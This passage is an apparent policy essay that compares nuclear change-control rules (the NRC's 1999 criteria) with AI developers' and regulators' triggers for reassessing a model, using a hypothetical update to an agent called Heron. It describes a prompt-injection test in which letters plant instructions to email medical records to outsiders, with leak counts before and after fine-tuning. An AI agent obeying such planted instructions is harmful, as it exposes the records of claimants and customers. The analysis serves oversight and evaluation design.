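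Under the criteria that the NRC adopted in 1999, the plant needs a licence amendment first if the change would do any of the following:

- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed, or the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result
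- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of analysis that the report used to establish safety

A nuclear plant also needs a new sign-off from the NRC if a change would alter its technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its licence. Otherwise the plant can make the change without one, but it must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

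A change can fail these criteria even if it makes equipment more reliable on average. If a plant replaces two old analogue controllers with two digital ones that run the same software, each may be more reliable than the one it replaces, but a programming error could now stop both at once. If the original analysis assumed that only one would fail, the change makes possible a malfunction with a different result. Under the last criterion, a plant also can't make a change look safe by switching to a more generous method of calculation. Similarly, an AI developer shouldn't compare a new model's score in one harness with the old model's score in another.

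A rule like this needs a good description of what the reviewers relied on, and AI developers rarely have one. A plant's operator can check whether an accident is of a different type because the plant's report lists the accidents. Heron's developer has much less to compare with if the system card consists mainly of benchmark scores. It is also easier to judge whether an increase in risk is "more than minimal" for a pump than for an AI system. The industry's guidance treats a more than twofold increase in the likelihood of a malfunction as too much, but Heron's developer would need about 11,700 trials of each version to detect a doubling of the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

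### One update under several rules

Suppose Heron's developer releases an update in December 2026 that fine-tunes the model on 20,000 examples to make it ignore instructions planted in documents more often, and also lets the hosted agent email people outside the customer's company. The developer last assessed Heron fully in October, and the model's capability scores haven't changed. The developer is a large company that has signed the EU code, and Heron counts as a frontier model under both European and Californian law.

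The table shows what each rule would probably require. The company policies and the two American safety rules would not all apply to one developer, but applying them to the same update shows how they differ.

| Rule | Safety fine-tune | Permission to send email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-month schedule | Nothing until April | Nothing until April |
| Doubling of compute | Nothing | Nothing |
| Anthropic's policy | Coverage in the next Risk Report | The same, unless the tool makes the model significantly more capable |
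| OpenAI's framework | Probably nothing new | A new assessment if the old reports no longer fit and a severe harm is plausible |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Probably nothing new | A new assessment only if this counts as a meaningful new capability |
| EU code of practice | A full assessment if the model's tendencies change materially | A full assessment before release if the new access is material |
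| EU high-risk rules | Nothing yet; from December 2027, only for high-risk uses | The same |
| California's SB 53 | A report if the company's own definition covers it | The same |
| A plan like the FDA's | Release if the plan describes it and it passes | New approval, unless the plan describes it |
| A rule like 50.59 | A written evaluation, with approval only if it could make something worse | Approval first, because a new type of accident is possible |

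The time and compute triggers would not require a new sign-off for the update, and a capability trigger might not either. The nuclear rule is the strictest about the email permission because it depends on what the change makes possible, and an agent that could only draft emails can now send a claimant's medical records to a stranger. The EU code could also require a new sign-off, but only if the developer first decides that the change is material.

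The rules also differ on whether to judge the two parts separately. Suppose testers send each version 1,000 letters, each containing a planted instruction to email records to an outsider, and count the leaks.

| | Without email permission | With email permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Before the fine-tune** | 0 | 60 |
| **After the fine-tune** | 0 | 15 |

Customers are moving from the top left cell to the bottom right, from no leaks to 15, even though the developer could truthfully report that its safety training prevents three-quarters of the leaks. The FDA's impact assessment would show this increase because it covers the changes together. Under the nuclear industry's guidance, engineers have to evaluate a change's bad effects even if it also has good ones. A developer that applied this to Heron would have to explain why 15 leaks were acceptable or limit which addresses the agent can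 write to.

An update can also escape a trigger if the developer divides it into small steps. If five updates each raise Heron's score on a hacking test by 15%, the score doubles (1.15 to the power of 5 is 2.01), but a rule that reacts to a 20% gain over the previous version never applies. Anthropic's release trigger compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks the company has publicly analysed, so the baseline can rise with each published system card. The company's scheduled Risk Reports reduce this problem. The nuclear rule has a milder version of the problem, because plants compare each change with a safety report that they keep updating.

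When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has an authorised change plan, medical device law requires the comparison to use the older device as the FDA cleared it, before any changes under the plan. Heron's developer could likewise compare every candidate with the last fully assessed version, and count all the tools, permissions and training added since then as one change.
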